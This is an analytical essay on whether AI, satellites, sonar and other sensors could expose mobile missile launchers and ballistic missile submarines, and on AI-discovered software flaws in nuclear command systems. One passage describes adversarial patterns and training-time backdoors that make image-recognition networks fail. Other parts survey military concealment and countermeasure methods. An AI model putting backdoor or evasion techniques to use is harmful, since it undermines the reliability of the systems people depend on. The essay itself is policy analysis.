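North Korea is the most favourable case for the attacker, because it is small and has wealthy, technologically advanced enemies nearby. Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), used commercial mapping software to estimate how much of the country's road network American sensors could observe. They included radar satellites, drones flying outside North Korean airspace and stealthy drones that could probably fly inside it. They found that the satellites could image the roads around missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and the drones could watch the entire network indefinitely. They consider this an underestimate, because they left out optical satellites, allied satellites and sensors hidden on the ground.

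The satellites alone would not be enough, because in 90 minutes a launcher could in principle reach any point in an area equal to about a seventh of North Korea. The result depends on the drones, and sending them into North Korean airspace before a war would be a serious provocation. Lieber and Press also measured whether a sensor could see a road, which is easier than recognising a launcher on it. They concede in a footnote that the result does not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China, as Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*. China has about 80 times the area of North Korea.

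Even in North Korea the targets are numerous and well hidden. According to CSIS, missile bases there usually lie in narrow, dead-end mountain valleys and keep their launchers underground. Crews would drive the launchers out before firing, because the bases aren't launch sites. A valley with one exit is easy to watch, but an attacker who misses the launchers leaving has to search the road network. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. An attacker who couldn't tell which launchers had nuclear warheads would have to pursue all of them.

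In *Hide and Seek* (2021), Thomas MacDonald, then a doctoral student at MIT, modelled the whole pursuit of mobile launchers as well as satellite coverage. He designed constellations of radar satellites and ran repeated simulations with random variation to see how often they would detect launchers. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position would grow, and how many weapons it would take to cover the resulting area. He tested this against model forces based on those of a major nuclear power and a weaker one. He found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that the other side could defeat the system with cheap countermeasures or ones it already had.

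The cost estimate is the part most likely to become outdated. It implies several billion dollars per satellite if 50 are enough, and the price of small radar satellites suggests that a future system could cost much less. Cheaper satellites would make the cost-exchange ratio less lopsided, but they would not by themselves overcome a disguise or a well-chosen hiding place.

In a letter to the newsletter *Physics and Society*, Rachel Carr and MacDonald objected that Lieber and Press had listed the seekers' improvements without comparing them with the hiders'. Lieber and Press replied that countermeasures exist but have become more demanding. A few decades ago, a launcher crew deep inside its own country had little to fear from surveillance. Now it has to time its movements around radar satellites, deal with hidden ground sensors and anticipate other methods of detection. They argued that rich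 states can manage this but poorer ones will struggle.

MacDonald partly answered this in a later talk, described in CISAC's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023). He argued that current scholars implicitly assume crews will operate their launchers badly. He found that simple changes in how crews operate would make launchers easy to protect today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. Both sides expect a competent, well-funded state to keep its launchers safe for now, but they disagree about how many states fit that description and how long the launchers will stay safe.

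### What image recognition adds

As the number of satellites grows, they produce more images than people can examine, and machine learning helps most with this volume. A neural network is software that learns from labelled examples, such as thousands of images of trucks and launchers, by adjusting its internal settings until it sorts them correctly. It can then examine new images without tiring.

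In a test published in 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri trained neural networks to find surface-to-air missile sites in satellite photographs of about 90,000 square km of south-eastern China. With the software's help, analysts completed the search in 42 minutes instead of 60 hours, with about the same accuracy of 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate how well software can now find fixed sites.

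Launchers are much harder to find than anti-aircraft sites, which have a distinctive layout and will still be in place after an hour-long search. In 42 minutes a launcher could drive 35 km. Human analysts can also find bases without being able to track the vehicles that leave them. CSIS (2025) confirmed from open sources that North Korea has an undeclared base at Sinpung-dong, near the Chinese border, which probably houses six to nine intercontinental missiles and their launchers. An attacker would therefore know where to start looking, but not where the launchers would be in a war.

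There is still no good public figure for how often software recognises a nuclear launcher in the field. Bracken describes the American, Chinese and Russian programmes for hunting mobile targets as highly secret. Israel and the United States probably learned a lot from the air wars against Iran in 2025 and 2026, but they have not published a recognition rate. Fetter and Sankaran note that neural networks outperform people on many benchmark tests but often fail in real use, though many observers expect time and experience to fix this.

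False alarms would be a serious problem even for good software, because trucks far outnumber launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 trucks of similar size. Software that recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes only 1 per cent of trucks for launchers would flag 95 launchers and 1,000 trucks. Only about 9 per cent of the flagged vehicles would be launchers.

A second sensor with the same error rates would shrink the list to about 90 launchers and ten trucks, if its errors were independent of the first sensor's and the attacker pursued only vehicles that both flagged. This supports Bracken's view that no single sensor will produce a breakthrough. He expects attackers to combine satellites with drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and human agents, and he thinks they will need AI to direct these sources and extract targets from them. The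 Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* likewise treats radar, optical images and AI as parts of one targeting system.

Combining cameras and radar helps less if the same disguise works against both. A launcher that looks like an ordinary truck may get past both sensors, so their errors are not independent. Combining the data also takes time. In Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), nuclear proliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis doubted that the United States could integrate so much data reliably and get it to the right people soon enough to act. AI has since made sorting the data much faster, but secure communications and the decision to attack still take time. A government planning a disarming strike would also want a very low error rate before relying on the result.

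### Decoys, jamming and altered images

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so the simplest countermeasure is to stay hidden when one is overhead. Thomson (1995), in *Satellite Vulnerability*, warned that states could conceal their forces by tracking American reconnaissance satellites. This works well when there are only a few satellites, with long gaps between passes. A constellation of hundreds could close the gaps, and missile crews would then have to rely on tunnels, cover or disguise.

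Disguising launchers as something common may be more effective than building decoys, which have to imitate a launcher convincingly. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile carried in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. Better image recognition would not help, because the vehicle had no visible features to set it apart. An attacker would need other evidence, such as an informant's report or an intercepted signal.

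States can fake radio signals too. Several satellites can locate a transmitter by comparing the signals they receive, which puts a launcher or command post with a distinctive signal at risk. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce large numbers of false transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones. They think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. It could also jam radars, cover vehicles in material that absorbs radar waves, or send its orders by landline.

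Image recognition also has weaknesses. Researchers have shown that changes a person would hardly notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites work on physical patterns that interfere with the detection of objects in aerial images, and on "backdoors", hidden flaws planted during training that make a network fail when it meets a particular trigger. The patterns are a less certain defence in practice, because one that fools one network may not fool another, and paint that confuses a camera does little to a radar, which responds to shape and material. A backdoor would be more damaging because one flaw could affect every image the network examines, but somebody would have to plant it undetected.

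States can also attack the satellites. Townsend (2021), in *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat*, reports that Russia and China were developing ground-based lasers to counter imaging satellites in low orbits. Using these lasers during a crisis is dangerous because blinding a satellite may look like preparation for a larger attack.

AI helps both sides, but the side hiding its missiles has the easier task. Only a few of its launchers need to survive, whereas a disarming strike has to find nearly all of them at about the same time. Fetter and Sankaran point out that states may never practise with all their countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker can't be confident that software trained on peacetime images will work in a war. The attacker could learn from its mistakes in a long conventional war, but it would have little chance to do so before a nuclear strike. The hider can test its camouflage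 against commercial satellite images and recognition software, but not against a rival's secret systems.

This advantage could shrink. Townsend expected constant, high-resolution coverage of the whole globe before 2030. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) forecast that the major nuclear powers would lose the survivability of their second-strike forces in 20 or 25 years, as AI learned to locate mobile missiles in vast numbers of images. Constant coverage is plausible if governments pay for enough radar satellites. The second forecast is much harder to fulfil, because the attacker would also have to see through disguises and deliver weapons before the launchers moved. Neither essay works through those steps as MacDonald's models do.

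### How fear of detection changes behaviour

Chinese analysts had to take American space-based radar into account although the United States had not built it and its effectiveness was disputed. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, examined whether a proposed American radar constellation could follow China's DF-31 missiles. He doubted that it could do so persistently if China took relatively simple countermeasures, but concluded that the size of the American arsenal left the missiles' survival uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China & Nuclear Arms Control* (2009) summarised a paper in which Li and Nie Hongzhen listed space-based radar among the American policies putting new pressure on China.

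One response is to build more missiles. In 2019, American intelligence forecast that China would double its nuclear forces within a decade. Bracken suggests that this expected growth may have reflected Chinese awareness of how effective AI-directed searches could become. This is a guess about motives, and American missile defences are another possible explanation. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Physics and Society* (2018), worried that public claims of vulnerability would encourage worst-case planning in Moscow and Beijing. He noted that Russia was already keeping a larger share of its mobile missiles in the field. 38 North reports that North Korea has prepared to produce many more launchers, although most of the new missiles will probably be conventional.

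The United States now has a similar problem with its own conventional launchers. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, writes that it is uncertain whether US Army and Marine Corps launchers would survive against Chinese forces, and that countering surveillance may be crucial. American work on hiding these launchers could also show how Chinese crews might hide theirs.

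The usual way to protect mobile missiles in a crisis is to send them out of their bases, but this can make war more likely. Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so could provoke a rival to strike first. Satellites can add to this danger even without tracking launchers continuously. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker that detects preparations to leave may see a brief opportunity to destroy the launchers while they are still together. A government that fears this has a reason to disperse its launchers earlier, when the crisis might still have passed.

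## Whether AI and new sensors can expose ballistic missile submarines

Radar and cameras can search for a missile launcher on land but are almost useless against a submarine in deep water, because seawater absorbs most radio waves within metres and sunlight within a few hundred metres. Nuclear states therefore treat submarines as their best protection against a first strike. The Naval Submarine League, an American association that supports the submarine force, writes that missile submarines will soon carry nearly 70 per cent of the US strategic nuclear deterrent.

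Submarines in port are already easy to find, because satellites can photograph them. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) considers a war in which five of Russia's roughly ten missile submarines and five of China's roughly eight are at sea. A surprise attack on the bases could destroy the five Russian and three Chinese submarines left in port without any new sensor. The dispute is about whether AI and new sensors can expose the submarines at sea.

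### How submarines hide and how searchers find them

Sound travels much further under water than light or radio waves do, so navies search mainly with sonar. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It emits nothing, so the searcher can stay hidden, but it can't pick out a submarine quieter than the sea around it. Shipbuilders have spent decades isolating machinery from the hull to make submarines quieter, while ship traffic has made many seas noisier. Stefanick cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as a sign of how hard it is for submarines to detect one another.

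A submarine's noise depends heavily on its speed. Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away American equipment could detect the sound of Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

| Listening equipment | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones towed behind a ship | 1 to 6 km | 3 to 49 km |
| Large array fixed to the seabed | 5 to 63 km | 50 to 90 km |

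Missile submarines on patrol move slowly. Acoustic detection ranges vary widely because water temperature, the seabed and background noise all affect how far a sound carries. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. But the pulse must travel out and back, and the hull reflects only a little of it, so the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, and can avoid the area. In the Yellow Sea, one kind of active sonar typically reaches only 3.5 to 5 km. A navy can improve on this by spreading silent receivers around a few loud transmitters, since the submarine cannot tell where the receivers are. This is practical near a friendly coast but very hard in mid-ocean.

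A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance. Sensors can typically detect it at about 1 km. Some proponents claim a range of 6 km for quantum magnetometers, which use the behaviour of atoms to measure very weak fields. The signal at 6 km would be 216 times weaker than at 1 km, but the natural background would not weaken with it. For this reason, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a 2025 MIT bachelor's thesis, concludes that such sensors may improve detection but are unlikely to destabilise deterrence.

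A moving submarine disturbs the water, and the disturbance can spread to the surface and change the ripples that radar satellites record. American and Soviet scientists studied this idea intensively from the 1970s. Chinese simulations and the American studies made public suggest that radar can sometimes detect a wake, but is much less likely to do so if the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong. Stefanick found no evidence that radar can reliably track a missile submarine that stays deep and slow.

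Laser sensing, or lidar, fires pulses of light into the sea and measures the reflections. *Transparent Oceans* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) reports that a Chinese institute hopes to pinpoint submarines from orbit at depths of up to 500 metres. Water scatters the light on the way down and back up, and clouds, which cover the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the time, block it. Stefanick also estimates the power required. A satellite moving at 7,000 metres a second passes over a hull 10 metres wide in about a seven-hundredth of a second. To hit the hull with three pulses, the laser must fire about 2,000 times a second, which takes about 2 kilowatts at one joule per pulse. That is a fifth of the power of the smallest laser weapons, and the beam would examine only a narrow strip of ocean.

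### Finding one submarine and following all of them

A disarming strike requires the attacker to track the whole fleet at the same time, whereas a single detection is enough to protect a convoy or sink one submarine.

Stefanick shows how slow a search would be with an example in which ten American attack submarines, the kind that hunt other vessels, look for five missile submarines in 3 million square km of sea. The Americans know which 600,000 square km each target is patrolling and send two attack submarines to each area. Each one detects anything within 10 km and moves at 10 km/h, so a pair covers 400 square km an hour and needs about 63 days to sweep its area once.

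A moving submarine may enter water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found it after t days is then roughly 1 - e^(-t/63), which reaches about 95 per cent after 180 days. The chance of having found all five is only about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180. These figures overstate the hunters' chances, because Stefanick leaves out false alarms, decoys and any attempt to attack the hunters. Hunters that found a submarine would also have to stay with it, perhaps for months, while the others kept searching.

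During the Cold War, American crews avoided this search by waiting near Soviet ports and following submarines as they left. Stefanick thinks this is still the most plausible method, but it has become harder. Passive sonar reveals the direction of a sound but little about its distance, so the following submarine has to manoeuvre to locate the target. It must be able to move faster than the target without making more noise. American submarines had that advantage over Soviet ones, and Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain it. In 2021 an American general described Russia's newest attack submarines as nearly as quiet as American ones.

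Satellites or aircraft could in principle replace the follower by detecting each submarine at intervals. Suppose a satellite network passes over every three hours, divides the ocean into patches of 100 square km, and raises a false alarm in one patch out of a thousand. If it detects the submarine on every pass, a target moving at 10 km/h can have travelled at most 30 km since the last detection. The target must then be in one of about 28 patches, so false alarms will seldom cause confusion. If the network detects the submarine on only one pass in ten, the average gap between detections is 30 hours. The target could then be in any of about 2,800 patches, with roughly three false alarms among them on each pass. These soon produce several possible tracks, and the network cannot distinguish the real one.

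Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software loses its targets even with unlimited computing power. The threshold depends on the sensors and sea conditions.

Submarine fleets are vulnerable because they are small. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target would have a 77 per cent chance of destroying all of five submarines, but less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying all of 100 land launchers. A submarine force therefore relies on every vessel being very hard to find, and a breakthrough in sensing could expose them all at once, a common-cause failure. However, each submarine carries a dozen or more missiles, so an attacker who misses one can still expect devastating retaliation.

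### Why Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to find

Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans*, argues that whether missile submarines can be found depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. American missile submarines sail directly into the Atlantic and Pacific, where they can hide in tens of millions of square km. Stefanick estimates that their patrol areas are about ten times the size of the Chinese or Russian ones. At the same search rate, it would take nearly five years to have a 95 per cent chance of finding each American submarine.

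China and Russia start from worse positions. Their submarine bases are close to American allies, and Chinese submarines must pass through straits that Japan and the United States monitor to reach the open Pacific. Since Finland joined NATO, Russia's most sensitive northern bases have been within 200 km of alliance territory. Chinese submarines have also been noisier than American ones, although a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough to be found with high certainty once a crisis had begun.

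China and Russia therefore keep their missile submarines in bastions, home waters they defend with aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors. China's include the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, and Russia's include the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. An adversary has less water to search in a bastion, but the search is more dangerous. Defending a bastion also occupies warships that the two countries could use elsewhere.

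Hunting there would also leave the United States with fewer attack submarines for other missions. It had about 50 in 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. Stefanick's example, applied to China and Russia at once, would occupy 20 of them while the navy also needed them to defend Taiwan and protect aircraft carriers. Chinese and Russian missile submarines are therefore safer if the United States is fighting a conventional war.

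In such a war, American crews hunting Chinese attack submarines might come across missile submarines in the same waters, and Beijing could take this for the start of a disarming campaign. A study of China's sea-based deterrent that Stefanick quotes suggests Washington may have to give up some conventional advantage to reduce this risk, for example by limiting operations against the missile submarines.

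### What underwater drones could add

Underwater drones could put more sensors in the water without risking crews. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* argues that mobile, active sensors are making submarines easier to detect. This is probably true near coasts and straits, but in the open ocean drones are constrained by limited energy and communication.

Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that an American drone with an improved hydrogen and oxygen power source could travel about 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, which is less than 13 days of continuous movement. At twice that speed, its range would fall to 560 km, or a little over a day. A missile submarine can stay at sea for months. Diesel engines would extend a drone's range but are noisy. Stefanick expects that a quiet nuclear-powered drone would end up nearly as large and expensive as an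 attack submarine.

The alternative is a relay, in which each drone hands the submarine over to the next. This requires drones to be waiting everywhere the submarine might go. If they can signal to one another over 10 km, covering 10 million square km takes a grid of about 100,000 drones, with many more in transit or under repair. At an assumed $1 million each, the grid would cost $100 billion, about as much as the United States plans to spend on its new missile submarines. With cheaper drones, the hunter could therefore spend less than the submarines cost. Cheaper drones would not solve the communication problem, because a signal that carries 10 km under water is loud enough for the submarine to hear.

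Drones are much more useful to the side protecting the submarines. Its drones can recharge at nearby stations, report to shore by cable and use loud active sonar, because they don't need to hide. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a drone called Surrogat that can travel 1,400 km and imitate a submarine to draw hunters away. It is unclear whether the Russian navy has it in service.

Progress with large underwater drones has been slower than the publicity suggests. O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, reports that the American Orca drone is about five years late and that another, Manta Ray, may take a decade to become operational. China paraded two very large models in September 2025, but Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that outsiders cannot tell whether they work or are misdirection. Ukraine attacked a Russian submarine with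 an underwater drone in December 2025, but the submarine was in port, so the attack is little evidence that drones can find submarines at sea. Drones that watch harbour entrances or lay mines near them are a more realistic threat than drones that follow submarines across an ocean.

### The dispute over transparent oceans

Reports of breakthroughs in submarine detection appear often. The Guardian observed in 2025 that most come from China and that much of the material is speculative. In the best-known forecast, a study for the Australian National University, Bradbury and colleagues estimated an 80 per cent probability that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s.

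That figure summarises expert opinion. At a two-day workshop in May 2019, the group settled on ten issues that would decide the matter, among them batteries, underwater communication and counter-detection (ways for submarines to avoid being found). Each issue had two possible outcomes, which started at even odds. The group then judged how strongly success in one field would lead to success in another. They generally chose 90 per cent for fields that had advanced rapidly, such as computing, and 75 per cent for fields that had advanced steadily, such as batteries. They added opinions from 16 publications, weighted by reliability, and used a program called Intelfuze to combine everything.

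The result ranged from 71 per cent, for a searcher without favourable geography, to 88 per cent if submarine designers made no progress in counter-detection. The narrow range makes the conclusion look more reliable than it is. Almost every opinion in the model favoured detection, and the group did not calculate how far any sensor could reach. A 2015 report by the defence analyst Bryan Clark supplied evidence on eight of the ten issues, so a mistake in it would have affected most of the model. Germain Boussarie's research on traces of shark DNA in seawater counted as strong evidence that new sensors would be able to detect quiet submarines.

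Bradbury and colleagues call an ocean transparent if sensors can detect a large object in it. They did not estimate the chance of tracking a whole fleet, so an attacker could still be unable to carry out a disarming strike in an ocean that meets their definition.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, took the opposite approach and examined the physics of each technology. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only gradually. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, he explained that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that now limit detection, while satellites and lasers would need advances well beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades,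 but a summary of his article limits this conclusion to "currently survivable" forces, which makes it less reassuring for a state with noisy submarines.

AI helps with passive sonar because a neural network can learn to recognise a submarine's sound among many others. Stefanick reports that the best systems combine neural networks with knowledge of how sound moves through the ocean, but that even these do worse as the signal gets fainter. They also need recordings to learn from. A navy with fixed microphones in its own waters has much more to train on than a foreign navy, because it can record the background noise continuously and knows which of its vessels passed by.

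This supports Stefanick's main claim, that new technology will protect submarines more than it threatens them. He treats a bastion as two searches, with the hunter looking for the missile submarine while the defender uses sensors to look for the hunter. If the defender's search is three times as fast as the hunter's, the defender finds the hunter first in three cases out of four. Adding sensors to home waters is cheap compared with adding attack submarines. China announced plans in 2017 to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas, and Russia has been installing seabed sonar in the Arctic.

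Jones and his colleague David Victor reach a similar conclusion in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), where they describe the seas as "far from transparent". AI can link many sensors and weapons on land and in the air into what planners call a kill web. According to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), Jones and Victor argue that physics sharply limits such networks under water, so stealth will matter more there than connections between devices.

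The sceptics have the better case for the next two decades, because they address the steps that a disarming strike would require. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since Stefanick and Jones belong to the same Brookings centre and all of the sceptics depend on unclassified research. That research could miss a breakthrough, because a navy that made one would try to keep it secret. The two camps also forecast different periods. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for 20 years "and beyond", so his firmest judgement extends to the mid-2040s, while Bradbury and colleagues were writing about the 2050s.

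### If AI speeds up the research itself

Forecasts of this kind assume that science will advance at about its usual pace. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) instead consider a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The decade to 2040 would then produce a century of progress, bringing sensing technology to the level it would otherwise have reached in 2130. The United States expects to keep its 12 new Columbia-class missile submarines in service until 2080. Before the last of them had gone on its first deployment, sensing technology would already be 50 years ahead of what their designers had to plan for.

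Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a prediction. It is still the most serious challenge to the sceptics, because at that speed Stefanick's 20 years of safety would shrink to two. The wider claim that AI-driven research could disarm a rival rests on similar reasoning.

Faster research could extend what navies can do within the limits of physics. Making a magnetic sensor that works at 1 km 1,000 times more sensitive would extend its range only to 10 km, because the signal weakens with the cube of distance. A slow submarine carrying the improved sensor would still face the months-long search in Stefanick's example. An aircraft carrying it at 700 km/h would sweep 14,000 square km an hour, and 30 aircraft in the air at all times could cover 10 million square km in about a day. Natural magnetic noise and decoys would probably defeat this scheme, but present-day studies cannot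 rule out that much better models of the ocean could filter out the noise. Stefanick urges the United States to keep testing new sensors in case it has missed some combination of effects.

Other parts of the work would not speed up as much. Scientists have to test sensors at sea in different seasons, and shipyards and factories have to build them. The Orca's delays had little to do with a shortage of scientific ideas. Faster research would also help countries hide their submarines by designing decoys, jammers and quieter machinery, although they could not easily replace a hull meant to last for decades. The danger is greatest if one country gets the faster research several years before its rivals.

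The rival's warning time would depend on the kind of advance. Stefanick notes that a network of sensors across an ocean would be highly visible, giving the other side time to prepare countermeasures. Better software for microphones already on the seabed would give no such warning, and Sanchez considers AI for passive sonar the only promising advance. A government that feared such an advance could send more submarines to sea, rely more on land-based missiles, or adopt launch on warning. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that a state confident in its surveillance might, for its part, find reasons to strike first.

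## AI-discovered software flaws and the systems that command nuclear forces

Even a submarine that no enemy can find needs an order before it can retaliate. It gets that order through nuclear command and control, which either a bomb or a software fault can disable. In 2026, AI models flagged tens of thousands of possible software flaws. An attacker that could not destroy the weapons might hope to use such flaws to prevent retaliation.

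### The parts of the system and how they can fail

The American nuclear command system has five tasks: to detect and assess an attack, adapt war plans, connect the president with advisers, transmit and carry out the president's orders, and manage the forces. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes it as a network with hundreds of parts.

| Part | American examples | What its loss could mean |
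|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Infrared satellites; radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain | Leaders miss a real attack or see a false one |
| Command posts | The Pentagon; a bunker at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania; aircraft that can take over from both | Nobody with authority can decide |
| Communications | Satellites; radio links to aircraft; very low frequency radio for submarines | Crews receive no orders |

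The command system must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. These demands conflict. An extra route for launch orders makes it harder for an enemy to block a real order, but it also gives a mistaken or false order another way to reach a crew.

American warning systems have produced false alarms without any enemy involvement. In 1979 a training tape made computers report a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip did the same. Both times nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert. The Pentagon responded with guidance calling for two independent sources of warning that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites.

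If each of two types of sensor raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Requiring both to agree also makes real attacks easier to miss. If each type detects an attack 95 per cent of the time, both detect it only about 90 per cent of the time. A flaw in software that processes both signals would undo much of the protection against false alarms, because it could produce two matching alarms.

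Leaders who suspect that an enemy has tampered with their computers may not know whether to trust what they show. A screen showing no threat could mean that there is none or that the sensor has stopped working. An attack that only creates this doubt could delay retaliation or frighten leaders into launching early.

The United States has backups for most of these functions. Navy aircraft can relay orders to submarines and send launch commands to land-based missiles if the ground posts are gone. However, Hays notes that many important sites are close to Washington or Colorado Springs, where a coordinated attack or a natural disaster could affect several at once.

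### Audits and acknowledged cyber operations

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2018 that military testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team gained access to a system within an hour and full control within a day. In another case, the programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test. Officials often believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

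The GAO did not name the systems, so its report cannot show how well nuclear command would withstand an attack. But it does show that the owners of a weapon system can be wrong about its security for years, even when they have test results.

Governments have also used cyber operations in war. Trinkunas and Lin note that the United States has acknowledged using them in its June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and in the January 2026 operation that removed Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Officials kept the details of the Iranian operation secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the cyber part contributed.

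In both cases the United States combined cyber operations with conventional force against a country without nuclear weapons. Cyber operations in such an attack may need to disrupt the enemy for only a few hours, while aircraft are overhead. Their failure would put those aircraft at risk, whereas failure during a disarming strike could lead to the destruction of the attacker's cities. Both cases are therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work against a nuclear power. Russian and Chinese planners will probably prepare for that possibility anyway, because they know even less than Washington does about what American cyber forces can do.

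### How many flaws AI has found, and how many people have fixed

Language models have become much better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read, reports flaws to the maintainers who look after each program, and publishes a running count. The security firm VulnCheck examined this count twice, in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers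 with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Anthropic's findings | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Anthropic thus added nearly 12,000 findings in two months, while the number of recorded fixes rose by 15.

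Only 0.6 per cent of the findings count as fixed, but this figure makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because most findings are candidates that nobody has confirmed. Anthropic wrote in October that its staff had checked only about 6,000 of some 29,000 by hand. A fairer comparison uses only the flaws that maintainers know about. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 4,866 of the flaws Anthropic had reported did not yet have a recorded fix, so maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws reported to them. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the ledger leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The true number of fixes is therefore higher, but nobody outside those companies knows by how much.

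AI can write repairs too, but less reliably. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to fix six serious flaws under varying conditions (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). They counted a fix as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates, and some fixes passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. Models released since then may do better, but an expert would still need to check each repair to a nuclear command system.

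Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that researchers publish. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. The French technology site Clubic reported in November that VulnCheck put the share for all flaws recorded in 2026 at about 1.4 per cent. By VulnCheck's count, the 442 entries were roughly 0.5 per cent of the year's total, which implies about 88,000 flaws overall and about 1,200 exploited.

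These figures mostly describe attacks that somebody noticed. A government that had found a way into a rival's nuclear command system would probably save it for a war, so the figures would not include it. They are therefore poor evidence about the danger to nuclear forces, but better evidence that finding flaws has become much easier while fixing them still takes skilled people. This gap favours the attacker wherever both sides can examine the same software.

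### The outages of November 2026

In October 2026 researchers using OpenAI's technology found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use, according to ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying and codes, and the FBI told organisations to update PHP immediately or take their systems offline. Scribner (2026) wrote in *Black October* that governments and companies around the world took websites down on 21 October. The attacks they feared were slow to appear, but American officials and security researchers had confirmed some by 27 October, according to Jones (2026) in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation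 of PHP flaws*.

A run of computer failures followed in November. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, give the sequence:

| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network; flights stopped nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction |
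| 16 November | Payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | The NSA's internal classified network | Maintenance, which officials linked to PHP |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Attackers breached an unclassified CIA system that month in a separate incident.

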